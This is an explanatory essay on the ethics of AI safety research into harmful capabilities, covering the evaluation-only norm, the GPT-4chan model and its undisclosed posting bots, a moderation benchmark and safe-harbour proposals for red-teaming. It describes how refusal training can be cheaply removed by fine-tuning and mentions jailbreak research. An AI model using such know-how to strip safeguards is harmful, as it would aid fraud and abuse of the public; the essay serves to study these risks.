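# Evaluating released AI models instead of fine-tuning them on harmful content: the ethics of safety research on harmful capabilities

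## What the norm asks of researchers, and why

The evaluation-only norm is a rule that some AI safety researchers set themselves when they study how people could misuse AI models. A researcher who follows it tests existing models with existing test material, keeps to the terms on which other people released that material, and creates no new harmful data or models. Some safety researchers instead train a model on harmful material to see how it changes, and some of them have good reasons for doing so.

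Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a public chat model could help a swindler defraud pensioners. She can give the model a published set of fraud-related requests and count how often it helps. If these seem too tame, she can write requests closer to what a real swindler would type. She can save the letters the model writes and ask fraud investigators how convincing they are. If the model declines, she can train it further on fraudulent letters until it stops declining, then measure what it can do. Each step tells her more about what a determined criminal could get out of the model, but also brings her closer to building the criminal's tool herself.

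### Models, refusals and tests

A language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training the program on an enormous body of writing. A released model is one that the public can already use. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and answer requests through a website or a programming interface, and their models are called closed. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who publishes the weights no longer sees, by default, what people do with the model and cannot take the copies back.

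Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, leaves the original parameters unchanged and produces an adaptor, a small file of changes that people can share separately and apply to their own copy of the model.

Developers also use fine-tuning for protection. In refusal training, they train a model to decline harmful requests, without necessarily removing the knowledge needed to fulfil them. So if the chat model declines to write to the pensioners, the researcher learns that the refusal training covers that request, but learns little about the letter the model could have written.

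Refusal training is also easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how one team reversed it in a large open-weight chat model from Meta, using LoRA and less than $200 of computing, and another found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. A third team did the same to a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A company can shut down such a service, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also rates safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models.

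Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. It ranges from asking once, to rephrasing the question or giving the model tools, to fine-tuning it for the task. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this, so that the test result understates what the model could do for a determined user. For example, a researcher who asks a refusal-trained model one blunt question about fraud and scores the refusal as zero has probably under-elicited.

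### Five acts and what they leave behind

A harmful artefact is a dataset, prompt set, output or model that would itself help someone do harm. The researcher in the fraud example has five options, which differ in what still exists after the study.

1. She scores a released model on existing data. A table of scores remains, and whatever answers she chose to keep.
2. She writes new harmful test items. A collection of requests remains, which somebody else could put to any model.
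3. She generates harmful outputs and keeps them. Now there are letters that a swindler could post tomorrow.
4. She fine-tunes a harmful model and keeps it private. A machine for writing such letters exists, and its safety depends on her passwords and her colleagues.
5. She releases that model, or just the adaptor. Anyone can have the machine, for good.

Scoring a model and keeping harmful outputs are harder to separate than they appear in the list. If a benchmark uses open-ended requests and the model complies, the researcher's logs will contain outputs such as working scam letters, whether she wanted them or not. Multiple-choice questions avoid this. Proxy questions, whose answers correlate with dangerous knowledge but are not themselves dangerous, also help. A folder of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that fulfills it, is already a training set, even if the researcher meant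 it only as a record of her test.

The order is also not a ranking by seriousness, which depends partly on the subject matter and on how many people have access. A set of detailed laboratory questions on an open website could do more damage than an abusive chat model on a locked computer.

Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers can hardly enforce limits on who may use published weights, citing Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as evidence. Once copies are out, users can pass them directly to one another even if the developer objects. Gated release, which limits access to people who identify themselves or accept conditions, therefore protects weights only as long as everyone admitted keeps their word. An adaptor is even easier to pass on because it is smaller than a full model.

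Some researchers openly fine-tune models to have a harmful trait so that they can study it. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice.

### Three promises that come apart

Under the norm, researchers promise to use public benchmarks, respect their release terms, and make no new harmful artefact. A researcher can keep one of these promises and break another. Someone who fine-tunes a fraud model entirely on openly licensed data has used public material and obeyed its terms, but has still made a harmful model. A researcher can also break the release terms without making anything new, for example by running a commercial test on a dataset whose owner allowed only research use.

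The promise about release terms offers some protection, because people who release sensitive data often do so on the understanding that it stays within research. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences on computational language research, asks authors whether their use of existing material fits its intended use, and tells them that derivatives of research data should not leave research contexts. A model fine-tuned on a dataset of abuse is plausibly such a derivative. How researchers collect data also matters, and finding text on a website does not entitle them to release it. A sample review in ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* faults authors who scraped a website under a false identity and released the results without the owners' approval.

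### Why anyone would accept the restriction

Much of the case for the norm rests on marginal risk, the expected harm an artefact adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models, which they compare with closed models and with older technologies such as web search. Applying it to a researcher's dataset or adaptor is a natural extension of their work.

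On this measure, scoring a released model on a public benchmark rates close to zero, because anyone can already use the model and read the questions. A fine-tuned harmful model is harder to judge. Someone who can undo refusal training for under 200 dollars has little need of the researcher's copy. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and a ready-made adaptor would let a swindler who lacks only the skill use a model without them. The low cost of the attack therefore doesn't settle the question in the researcher's favour.

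A proper estimate of marginal risk takes more work than most papers put in. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out the six steps of Kapoor's framework. For the fraud adaptor, the researcher would roughly start by saying who would use it and against whom. She would then work out how much fraud such people already commit, and how much banks and mail filters already stop. Next she would produce evidence of what the adaptor adds, assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and state her assumptions and uncertainties. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven common kinds of misuse, including scams, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Models have improved a great deal since, so that finding is old, but it does suggest some caution about a sentence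 like "our release poses minimal additional risk" when no estimate supports it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a second reason some years before chat models existed. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates several ways this can happen, of which three bear on AI testing:

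- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A dataset of working scam letters belongs here, and so, more or less, does a model that writes them.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to set a capable person to work on it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing. The facts are already public, and somebody's paper tells the adversary which of them deserve his time.

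The evaluation-only norm doesn't remove attention hazard. A ranking of public models by how readily they help with fraud contains no harmful text, but a swindler could use it to choose which one to download. Bostrom warns that discussing an idea can do further harm even when it is already public. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, because secrecy signals that the information is valuable. He is explicit that he is cataloguing possible harms, not measuring how common or serious they are. So the concept gives researchers a risk to check for, but it doesn't settle whether they should publish.

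Complicity is a different kind of reason, and for some people probably the strongest. Whatever the balance of risks, the researcher made the harmful model. In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) discuss a Stanford group that trained a model to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The group argued that governments were already doing this and that the study exposed the danger. Smith and colleagues reply that the group offered no support for the claim about governments, and so may have "introduced rather than exposed" the technique. This is a good reply because the group's defence depends on a factual claim about the world before the study, which somebody has to check. A researcher who tests a released model already knows that it was public before the study. When researchers condemned GPT-4chan in 2022, a model fine-tuned on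 hateful posts and deployed, they were also objecting to something its maker had chosen to build and release.

Research on harmful text also puts the people who read it at risk. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) identifies three groups at risk: the people the text is about, the people who collect and label it, and the people who read or review the resulting paper. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Annotators are most at risk because they read the text closely and repeatedly, and repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma. Reusing a benchmark spares a new team of annotators from writing and labelling another one, though whoever grades the model's answers still has to read them.

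Kirk and colleagues call it untenable to refuse all research that carries a risk of harm, and they point to chemists, who work with poisonous gases under safety protocols. They advise teams to brief members beforehand, check in with them regularly, arrange psychological support, and build software on dummy text so that fewer people open the real files. In print, they want authors to warn readers at least a page ahead, mark harmful examples visibly as not their own words, correct any false claims they quote, and protect the dignity of the people described. A checklist, HarmCheck, turns this advice into questions that authors answer in their papers. Kirk and colleagues say that they do not deal with the harm done later by models trained on harmful text. Their rules therefore cover much of the work of writing harmful test items and keeping harmful outputs, but almost none of the fine-tuning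 of harmful models.

The main objection to these reasons is that testing a model without fine-tuning it may underestimate the danger, because a criminal who fine-tunes the model will get more out of it than a researcher who only questions it. For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats an analysis of malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of worst-case assessment. OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release was an attempt at such an analysis.

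### What the conferences actually require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) do not have an evaluation-only rule. They tell researchers how to license, document, present and release what they have made, but do not forbid them from making a harmful dataset or model.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics comes close to the norm in its rules on data. Authors must respect the terms of licensed datasets and should stop using a dataset that its creator has withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. The rules on models concern release. Models with a high risk for misuse should be released with "necessary safeguards", such as a code of conduct that users have to accept. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal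 activity. But under the same code, authors should also give outsiders what they need to scrutinise an artefact, including weights, and disclose enough for others to reproduce the results. The code therefore gives a researcher who has fine-tuned a harmful model reasons both to share it and to withhold it.

NeurIPS enforces its code lightly. According to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), the conference adopted the code in April 2023, and ethics reviewers see a paper only if the programme committee flags a concern during the ordinary technical review. Every author must still fill in a checklist, which Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) reproduce with their answers in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. The eleventh question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk for misuse. Because the question covers only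 release, someone who fine-tuned a harmful model and left it on a private server could apparently answer "not applicable" in good faith. According to the guidance beside the question, effective safeguards are hard to provide, and authors should make a good-faith effort.

In the newest change, NeurIPS (2026) requires every new dataset in its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track to carry a machine-readable description of how its makers created it, its limitations and its intended use. The track presumably does not forbid researchers to make new datasets, since it exists to receive them.

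The ACL uses the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code as its general code. Its more specific rules are in a policy that its executive first approved in June 2024 and most recently approved, with changes, in September 2025. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) classes a breach of a data licence as a breach of scientific integrity. It lets authors include harmful material only if the material is legal in the United States, relevant to the technical content and helpful to the exposition. Authors must also put a warning before the material and follow the guidance of Kirk and colleagues. These conditions apply to printing harmful text and don't address who may train a model on it.

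One clause of the policy does treat the two kinds of research differently. Authors who describe a new way of making a model behave harmfully must tell its developer at least 30 days before they publish, and must document that they did. Cahill and colleagues exempt bad behaviour that appears "out of the box", with no adversarial technique. A researcher who asks a released model plain questions and reports that it helps with fraud therefore doesn't have to give advance notice, but she probably does if she discovers a new method of fine-tuning away its refusals.

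The submission checklist at ACL Rolling Review is even less strict. Authors answer questions about risks, licences, intended use and warnings to annotators, and the checklist lists gated release as one possible way to reduce harm. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and a "no" is not by itself grounds for rejection, but a paper that systematically leaves the questions unanswered will be returned without review.

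Authors also make promises of their own. Haupt and colleagues happen to make all three parts of the norm's promise in their checklist answers. They say that they used "only existing public datasets", that they followed each dataset's terms of release, and that what they plan to publish carries no risk of misuse beyond that of the underlying data. They study how to weight the questions in ordinary benchmarks of science, mathematics and common sense, so the promise did not restrict their work. The same promise would prevent the researcher with the fraud question from writing sharper requests and training the model past its refusals, which may be the only ways to find out how good the model's letters could get.

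## GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on hateful posts and deployed

Yannic Kilcher is a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel that explains AI papers. On 3 June 2022 he published a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from a hateful message board. He had also let the model post on that board as if it were a person, and put it online for anyone to download. Some of these actions are much easier to defend than others, but much of the dispute that followed treated them as a single act.

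### From archive to message board

4chan is a website where people post anonymously and threads disappear within days of going quiet. Its board /pol/, short for "politically incorrect", is notorious for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published an archive of over 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts from the board, dating from June 2016 to November 2019. Kilcher used this archive to fine-tune GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who became one of his critics, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that OpenAI's restrictions on its closed model GPT-3 would have stopped him.

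Kilcher then connected the model to a bot. The Next Web reports that it posted under the flag of the Seychelles and soon aroused suspicion, though some users thought it was a team of government agents. Its empty replies gave it away, because people on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not attach a picture. Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. For the last 24 hours, he had also run nine other bots, which most users had missed. Together the bots wrote over 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of the board's traffic that day. He adjusted them and ran them for one more day. By the end they had left over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, with no disclosure that a program was writing them.

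Along with the video, Kilcher released the model, the code to run it on a server and a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots.

He put the model on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing AI models, after contacting the company a few weeks earlier. Gorwa and Veale (2023) note in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the company had no content policy for such a case, so its staff worked out a response in public on the model's discussion page. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, first let the model stay, provided it carried clear warnings and the feature for trying it in a browser was turned off. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought researchers could learn from seeing what such a model did. Users replied that people had already downloaded it over a thousand times. On 7 June the company hurriedly restricted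 access to the model, and soon afterwards it stopped all downloads.

Kilcher opened a thread, *Conditions for availability*, to ask what terms would satisfy Hugging Face, and offered to accept warnings or registration. A staff member answered that the company would block the model indefinitely because it had found no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. By then the model had over 1,400 downloads, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022), and other people had posted copies elsewhere.

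### Reusing the archive

Kilcher's use of the data was the least objectionable part of the project. Papasavva and colleagues let anyone download the archive and offered it for research, including natural language processing. They suggested using it to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hateful and harmless. Training a text generator is not quite what they described, but it is language processing, and the training alone does not seem to have broken any release terms.

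There was also a precedent in *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, for which Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020) collected over 30 million messages from the /pol/ boards of 4chan and a similar site, 8chan. They turned the messages into word embeddings, lists of numbers that record which words appear in similar contexts, and released these for free to help detect hate speech. Unlike GPT-4chan, however, embeddings cannot write posts. Under the ACL reviewers' rule that derivatives of research data should stay in research contexts, Kilcher went wrong when he posted the model's output on the board and released its weights to the public. Papasavva and Zannettou both later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

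### Training the model, and the claim about truthfulness

Even severe critics of GPT-4chan accepted its training. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, wrote in *Decision to Post*, a thread KCramer opened on the model's page, that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". Kilcher's documentation, *GPT-4chan*, describes a plausible protective use for such a model, which is to compare how probable a sentence is under GPT-4chan and under the original GPT-J. If the sentence is much more probable under GPT-4chan, it probably resembles what people write on /pol/, and a moderator may want to look at it. Kilcher called his first results promising. Kurenkov lists four earlier projects that used models to generate hate speech to improve its detection, and none of them released a model trained to generate it.

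Kilcher advertised GPT-4chan's result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, quotes his claim that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" produces a more truthful model.

GPT-4chan's score on the TruthfulQA benchmark doesn't show that training on hateful posts made it more truthful. On the multiple-choice version that Kilcher emphasized, it scored 22.5%, while random guessing would score about 22.6%. The models it beat scored further below chance because they had learned the misconceptions expressed in the wrong answers. Kurenkov thinks the extra training made GPT-J forget some of these misconceptions, so its choices became more random. If he is right, fine-tuning on meaningless strings of characters would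 also have raised the score.

GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, but the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model can therefore do well by refusing to answer or by making true but irrelevant remarks. The automatic grader was also a language model, and Kurenkov doubts that it was trained on anything like GPT-4chan's answers.

A more modest version of the claim is that a benchmark on which GPT-4chan beats GPT-3 must be flawed. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) accepts this as a legitimate contribution to AI research. Kurenkov found no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way, though Mellor and The Next Web both reported that Kilcher had acknowledged the benchmark's shortcomings. Kilcher's documentation claims the higher score without that caveat. Even if he is given full credit for the finding, he needed only to train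 the model and test it in private, not to deploy the bots or offer the model for public download.

Later work suggests that researchers can learn some things from /pol/ without training models on its hateful content. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), researchers used a language model to remove the toxicity from exchanges on the board while keeping the facts, then fine-tuned a small model on the cleaned text. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 92% of quiz questions about facts from the original posts. Gemini Pro 1.5 recognised almost all of the small model's replies as machine-written before the fine-tuning, but missed 31% of them afterwards. So the cleaned text keeps at least some of the human manner that impressed Kilcher. Researchers who want to detect hate speech may still need the uncleaned posts.

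### Posting to people who did not know

Oakden-Rayner's main ethical objection was that Kilcher had used the bots to experiment on people without telling them or asking for their consent, on a forum that she said many teenagers use. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved it. Vee agrees that the deception broke the standards university review boards apply. But no board had authority over Kilcher, who worked outside any institution. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling".

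That describes his job, but who employed him made no difference to the people reading the posts. His better argument is that the bots did not change a place as foul as /pol/. He said they were milder than the regular users, that he had limited their number and running time, and that nobody there was hurt. He may well be right that most readers didn't care. But he had no way of knowing who was reading, and the groups that the posts abused had not consented either. The bots also had a visible effect on the board, where Mellor reports that users kept accusing one another of being bots after the real ones had gone.

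The posting is the hardest part of Kilcher's project to defend. According to Kurenkov, messages on Kilcher's public chat server show that Kilcher first meant to write a paper on whether the bots could pass for people, but later dropped the plan. He could have answered much of that question with informed volunteers. In his own documentation, he also strongly recommends against using the model in a real-world setting without understanding its behaviour and strictly limiting its scope, impact and duration. He did limit how long the bots posted.

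### Releasing the weights

Kilcher defended the release with what is in effect an argument from marginal risk. He asked Oakden-Rayner for one concrete harm from GPT-4chan that somebody could not already cause with GPT-J, an older model, or a list of swear words. The comparison with existing tools is the right one. GPT-J and the archive were both public, and a skilled person could have repeated the fine-tuning.

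Kilcher's demand for a documented harm is weaker, because marginal risk concerns expected harm and the model had been public for only a few days. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that nobody should need to wait for it to happen before calling the project foolish. Kurenkov adds that Kilcher had saved would-be harassers several steps by explaining the method, supplying the finished model and publishing code to run it. Kilcher replied that he had withheld the hardest part, the bot code, and that the model was bad at producing anything targeted. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely* (2022) points out that people with coding knowledge could have rebuilt the bots from the model.

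The added risk was probably modest, but Kilcher could easily have made it smaller. He offered the logs of the bots' conversations to researchers who contacted him, and Kurenkov asks why he did not share the model the same way. Hugging Face did not offer gated access at the time, and a staff member later wrote that the company should have asked him to delay the release.

### What the signatories condemned

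On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers.

Liang and Reich concede that AI researchers lack shared norms for developing and deploying large language models, but argue that researchers must still condemn clearly irresponsible practice, such as Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan. They object that he deceptively made over 30,000 posts imitating a community that they link to white-supremacist violence. They grant that one can imagine "a reasonable case for training a language model on toxic speech", for instance to detect and understand toxicity online, but they argue that the decision to deploy the bot fails "any test of reasonableness". Liang supported training on toxic text more readily when he announced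 the statement on Twitter, where, according to Vee, he wrote that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to do so.

The statement therefore doesn't support a ban on such training. It also doesn't show that Kilcher's own training was acceptable, because Liang and Reich never consider whether he had a reasonable case for it. They say even less about the release of the weights, which they mention only when they report that Kilcher called it a prank. They add that his "actions" deserve censure, which may or may not include the release. Vee summarises the statement as a censure of the release, a broader reading than its wording requires.

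Dustin Tran, then a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but would not support the statement. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that a condemnation letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that more civil and practical approaches must exist. He has a point, since Liang and Reich admit that the norms were missing and still name one man. His objection is stronger for the release, where the rules were unsettled, than for the deception, because researchers were obtaining consent from human subjects long before language models existed. Oakden-Rayner also received transphobic and other hateful messages after she criticised the project, and Kilcher condemned those messages.

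Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project. Vee doubted that the signatories could restrain the many other people who had the same free models and data but no institution supervising them.

### Later models trained on 4chan

In early 2025, a Hugging Face user called v2ray released new models trained on 4chan posts. *GPT4chan Series Release* announces one with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, along with adaptors for both. The training data come mostly from 2023 and exclude /pol/, so these models are not straightforward successors to Kilcher's. v2ray's stated reasons for making them are that they are fun to talk to, that they let people study how 4chan users write, and that nobody had made a serious 4chan model for a long time. The condemnation may have contributed to that gap, or few people may have been interested.

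In the announcement, v2ray asks people to use the models only for research and to check the output before posting it online. The smaller model, *GPT4chan-8B*, has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In March 2025 anyone could download it from Hugging Face, which was still blocking downloads of the original GPT-4chan.

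## Safety-Flag, a benchmark built only from public benchmarks

Kilcher suggested that moderators could use GPT-4chan to recognise hateful posts. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Yibo Hu, a researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, studied automated moderation without training a model on hateful text or writing any. Hu ran thirteen released models on test items from seven public safety benchmarks and published the models' verdicts. The study follows the evaluation-only norm almost completely, so its weaknesses give some idea of the norm's drawbacks.

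### False alarms and misses

A platform that uses a language model as a moderator shows the model a post or a chatbot exchange and asks whether to flag it. The model can flag something harmless (a false alarm) or miss something harmful, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake it tends to make.

Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each benchmark, about half of them harmful, so a model could not get full marks by flagging everything. The main comparison covers six open-weight general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had to choose (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass, and state its confidence. Hu added four guards, which are models that their developers trained specifically for moderation, and three more models for reference, two of them from OpenAI.

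Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Qwen2.5-32B scored best overall, flagging 19% and missing 9%, but Hu leaves it out of the ranking because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision. On the six benchmarks that suited them, the guards flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items, against an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50%.

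Which moderator is best depends on the platform. Hu puts the cost of using one at

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad. OLMo then costs 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541, or about 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B costs about 0.18. OLMo wins despite missing more than half of the harmful posts, because there are so few of them. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, OLMo's cost rises to 0.36 and Qwen's only to 0.22.

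Hu also checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, but a simple correction called temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It divides the log-odds of the model's answer by a fixed number, which Hu fitted separately for each model on half of the items. For Llama that number was about 9, which turns a 99% probability into one of about 62%. The verdict stays the same, since 62% is still more than half.

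A platform can also send the least confident verdicts to human reviewers. When Hu set aside the less confident half of the verdicts, Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8% on the rest, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

Some of these results depend on which letter stands for which answer. Hu reran four models on three benchmarks with the letters exchanged, so that (A) meant letting the item pass. In four of the twelve combinations, the model's typical mistake reversed. On Ethics, a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo had missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. After the exchange, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. This suggests that, at least on that benchmark, OLMo's mistakes came more from a tendency to pick (B) than from leniency.

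### What Hu released and what readers must fetch

Hu released the list of selected items by ID number, a harmful-or-harmless label for each, the prompt, every model's verdict and confidence on every item, the code and a leaderboard. The archive contains no text from the seven benchmarks. Readers who want to see an item must get it from the original source, on that source's terms, which vary a good deal:

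| Benchmark | Items | Licence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Requests paired with replies | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Open |
| XSTest | Requests, many of which only sound dangerous | CC BY 4.0 | Open |
| Ethics | Descriptions of moral and immoral actions | MIT | Open |
| WildGuard | Requests, some disguised to get past safeguards | ODC-BY | Gated, with responsible-use terms |
| Aegis | Requests and exchanges, labelled by type of harm | CC BY 4.0 | Open |
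| ToxiChat | Dialogue from Reddit | None specified | Open |
| ToxiGen | Machine-generated statements about social groups | Microsoft research-use agreement | Gated |

The MIT, CC BY and ODC-BY licences allow almost any use if users credit the source or keep its licence notice. CC BY-NC allows copying and adaptation only for non-commercial purposes. Anyone can download ToxiChat, but no licence covers its use.

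Hu argues that releasing ID numbers and labels is compatible with every source licence. This is convincing for the ID numbers but less clear for the labels, because BeaverTails already records whether each exchange is safe, and Hu derives the label from that record by a fixed rule. Hu licenses the label under CC BY, which allows commercial use, although the BeaverTails licence does not. Lawyers may disagree about whether copyright covers a yes-or-no judgement, and it is hard to see who would be harmed. Hu also prints two ToxiGen sentences in the paper as examples, one of them hostile to disabled children. Short quotations are normal in scholarship, but these are a small exception to the rule of pointing to the text without copying it.

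In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a test of 828 queries for AI systems that search the web and write reports. They took queries from five earlier safety benchmarks and had a language model write others to fill gaps, such as malformed or oversized requests. They release much of their material openly but say they will either withhold reusable attack templates and raw web captures or share them only under terms that ban redistribution.

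Benchmark authors can also put a canary string in their files, which is a unique run of characters that marks a file to be left out of training data. Developers can search for the string and delete whatever contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file. The string doesn't stop developers from training on the file if they never search for it, and it is lost when somebody copies the questions without it.

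### One item under a restrictive licence

To check Hu's result for a single ToxiGen sentence, a reader can freely copy its ID number, its label and every model's verdict. She can then recompute the false-alarm and miss rates without reading any hateful text, which also spares her the exposure that worried Kirk and colleagues.

To run a new model on the sentence, she must log in to Hugging Face, accept Microsoft's agreement, download the dataset and find the sentence by its ID. If Microsoft refused her request, withdrew the dataset or renumbered it, she could not repeat this part of the experiment. A colleague who already had a copy might not be allowed to send it to her. She would also have to check whether the agreement allowed her to submit the sentence to a closed model, since that means sending the text to another company.

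Companies may lose more. Hu intends Safety-Flag partly for businesses choosing a moderator, but a business that tests its own model on BeaverTails is plausibly making commercial use of the data. It could read Hu's leaderboard but might have to leave out BeaverTails when adding its own model. This might not matter much, because dropping any one benchmark left Hu's ranking of the models by overall score unchanged.

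### Companies' terms for their models

Hu had little trouble with the models' terms of use. Most of the models are open-weight, and OpenAI supplied credits for its own through a programme for researchers. Judging a hateful sentence also doesn't require a model to write one. A researcher who asks a closed model to write letters for swindling pensioners would have more trouble, because the company's usage policy probably forbids the request even if the benchmark's licence allows it.

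In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. They found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in them, including work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars because it refused to refund him.

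Such terms also affect which risks researchers study. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers pick milder problems to avoid trouble, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the research they knew of focused on Meta's open-weight Llama models and on models from OpenAI, which often enforced its terms loosely. This evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred altogether.

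Several companies had already promised not to sue some researchers, but mostly for work on traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing without an explicit legal promise, and OpenAI extended its protection to academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

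Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under computer-misuse or copyright law, and would waive any terms that forbid their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer independent review of applications for access, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would stay within agreed systems, respect privacy, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

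Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not get protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on what they did, which a court could examine afterwards. A swindler who sent the letters would get no protection. But a company can only promise not to sue, so a researcher who produces illegal content could still face prosecution.

A follow-up paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), addresses what happens after someone finds a flaw. A weakness in one model often exists in others, yet researchers may tell only one developer, or nobody. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and, if the flaw is in the system's outputs, gives its frequency. A central body would send the report to every affected company and later publish it.

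Progress has been slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Adopting it is voluntary (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), so a researcher presumably gains nothing from it when she tests a developer that hasn't signed up.

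### When breaking the terms could be justified

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to change their terms of service, but don't tell researchers to break them. Until the terms change, they write, a researcher must either wait for a reply from an access programme, which may never come, or risk losing her account. They also say that past research prohibited by the terms helped companies find flaws before those flaws caused major harm. If that is right, researchers who strictly obeyed the terms would have left some of these flaws for criminals to find first. The US Department of Justice took a related view of computer security in 2022, saying that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers. That policy limits prosecution but doesn't give anyone a right to ignore a contract.

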